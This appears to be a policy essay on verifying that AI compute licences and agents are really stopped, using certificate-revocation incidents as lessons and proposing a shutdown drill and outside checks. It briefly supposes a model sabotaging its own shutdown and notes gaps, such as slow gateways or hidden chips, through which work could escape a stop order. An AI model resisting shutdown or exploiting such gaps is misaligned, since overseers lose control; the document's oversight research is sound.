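Certificate Transparency logs give outsiders better evidence about real revocations. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends the logs a preliminary version called a precertificate. Anyone can then list what the CA issued during an incident, look up each serial number in the CA's CRLs, and compare the result with the CA's own account.

In October 2025, SHECA announced that it had no unrevoked faulty certificates left. Chrome's root program searched the logs and found 55 unrevoked entries with the same compromised keys. SHECA explained that these were precertificates. It had not received responses from enough logs in time, so it had never issued the final certificates, and it had searched only for issued ones. It revoked the 55 within hours.

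Chrome's team also found revocations that didn't list a stolen or exposed key as the reason. SHECA traced seven of these to a default setting in a partner's system. This could have affected users, because Chrome gives priority to revocations with that reason code. Another participant noticed that SHECA had described the keys as compromised in its published files, which meant the deadline was 24 hours, not the five days SHECA had been working to. SHECA accepted the shorter deadline in its revised report. That deadline had passed before it revoked its first large batch.

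Outsiders can also check the numbers. During Microsoft's delayed revocation, someone searched a database of internet scans and found 70,044,495 matching certificates, according to Microsoft PKI Services' incident page. Microsoft had counted 75,361,465, about 8% more.

Some of this checking is automatic. SSLMate runs two tools, *CRL Watch* and *OCSP Watch*. *CRL Watch* downloads CAs' revocation lists every four hours and publishes any failures, but it makes only basic checks. *OCSP Watch* takes random certificates from the logs and tests whether the CA answers properly about them. Neither tool can detect whether browsers received a revocation.

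An AI authority could keep a similar log, and chips or cloud providers could refuse any license that wasn't in it. The authority then couldn't secretly renew a license it claimed to have revoked. Publishing full entries would reveal too much about the few companies involved, but the authority could publish a digital fingerprint of each entry and show the contents to inspectors, who could confirm that nobody had altered them. The log wouldn't cover runs that never had a license.

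### A drill for compute authorization

One drill would run two identical jobs and revoke authorization for the test job but not the control job. This would work today with cloud accounts and agent gateways, and later with licensed chips if anyone builds them.

1. **Choose a live but expendable job.** It should use the same scheduler, gateways and partners as important work. An outsider should pick the date and location at random. Measure the share of enforcement points that the job reaches. The drill has already failed if it leaves one out, as SHECA's drills did.
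2. **Withhold renewal.** Record the decision to revoke just after the test job renews, since that leaves it the most residual authority. Measure how long it takes until every issuer refuses to renew. One further renewal is a failure.
3. **Cut the issuer's connection.** Block it shortly before the test job's authorization expires, and reconnect before the control job's outage tolerance runs out. Note which jobs are running just before reconnecting. If the test job is still running, an enforcement point has probably used soft-fail. If the control job has stopped, the system is too fragile.
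4. **Time the stop at every enforcement point.** The test job should attempt a harmless action through each one every second. Measure the time from the decision to the last action that each one accepts. Any time longer than the authorization's lifetime is a failure. A refusal caused by a broken network doesn't count as a success.
5. **Look for surviving work.** Before the drill, plant a few harmless delayed tasks in queues, schedules and helper agents. Measure how many the searchers find. The drill fails if a planted task runs after the stop, or if someone reports an "indeterminate" verdict as "stopped".
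6. **Restore service.** Issue a new authorization and resume from the checkpoint. Measure the time this takes and the work lost. It is a failure if the checkpoint won't load or the old authorization starts working again.
7. **Publish the result.** Give the time for each enforcement point and a date for each repair. Measure the days until publication and until the last repair. A report that gives only an average, or omits a partner, is a failure.

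The control job matters because a system that refuses every job would pass a test that checks only for refusals. Microsoft's root program checks both outcomes when it changes its list of trusted roots. In *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation*, Goodley (2025) asks affected CAs to test the change within five business days and confirm that certificates work or fail as expected.

At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, stopping a 64-chip job for an hour costs $128, compared with $200,000 for a cluster of 100,000 chips. But a small drill can't reveal problems that appear only at larger scale. Microsoft had a revocation playbook but had to adapt and validate it before it could safely revoke millions of certificates. An authority could test a whole cluster cheaply by letting its licenses expire at the end of a training run, before the developer gives the chips new work.

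### Why the slowest enforcement point matters most

Suppose a company runs the drill twice. Between the drills, it shortens the lifetime of its authorizations from five minutes to one. It also replaces its payment gateway, and a technician sets the new gateway to accept credentials up to 18 minutes after they expire, to allow for a slow clock. The figures in this scorecard are invented.

| Measure | Spring drill | Autumn drill |
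|---|---|---|
| Longest permitted stop time | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cloud scheduler | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Model gateway | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Database gateway | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Email gateway | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Code gateway | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Payment gateway | 5 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average stop time | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Slowest stop time | 5 minutes | 19 minutes |
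| Planted tasks found | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Control job interrupted | No | No |
| Time to restore service | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The average improved by a minute, but the company became much less safe. In spring, a helper agent already running elsewhere and making one $100 payment a second could have spent $30,000 after the decision to revoke. In autumn, it could have spent $114,000, and the five fast enforcement points would not have prevented this.

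The slowest chips also determine when a training run really ends, because the owner could restart it on whichever chips remain authorized.

This is also why the drill has to cover every enforcement point. If one gateway in 1,000 is broken, a random sample of 100 will miss it nine times out of ten, even though the sample gives a good idea of the typical stop time.

### Who could confirm a stop from outside

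A company that runs its own drill also reports its own results. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, Homeland Security would verify a company's compliance with a stop order by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" (telemetry means records the company's systems generate automatically). The bill sets no deadline for this verification.

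These checks come after a real order, and the bill doesn't expressly require companies to test their shutdown controls beforehand. It makes testing less risky, because a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery wouldn't count as a violation. But because structured testing doesn't count as an incident, a company probably wouldn't have to report a model that sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill, even though that would be a very clear warning. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to report failed drills without penalizing them for the failures.

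Each verification method has a weakness. Telemetry can arrive within seconds, but it comes from the company's own machines. An audit relies largely on the company's records, and inspectors can visit only a limited number of buildings.

Electricity meters could provide more independent evidence. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and a third of that when idle. If a cluster of 100,000 chips stopped working, its demand would fall from 140 megawatts to about 47, and the power company would see the drop almost at once. If demand stayed near 140 megawatts, the chips would still be working, though they might have moved from the forbidden run to other, permitted work. The meters could also miss 1,000 chips that secretly kept going, because those chips would add less than one megawatt, and a change in the weather could hide that by altering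 the need for cooling. Any generators and batteries on the site would need meters too.

Network data would help when a training run is spread across several sites, because the chips must keep exchanging results and an outside network operator could see that traffic stop. A run inside one building might send little traffic over outside networks.

Neither kind of data would help much in checking a single agent, which uses a tiny share of a data center. The best outside evidence would come from the services the agent used. A bank's or mail provider's logs could show whether the service had accepted any request under the old authority after the reported stop, and the agent's owner couldn't edit those logs.
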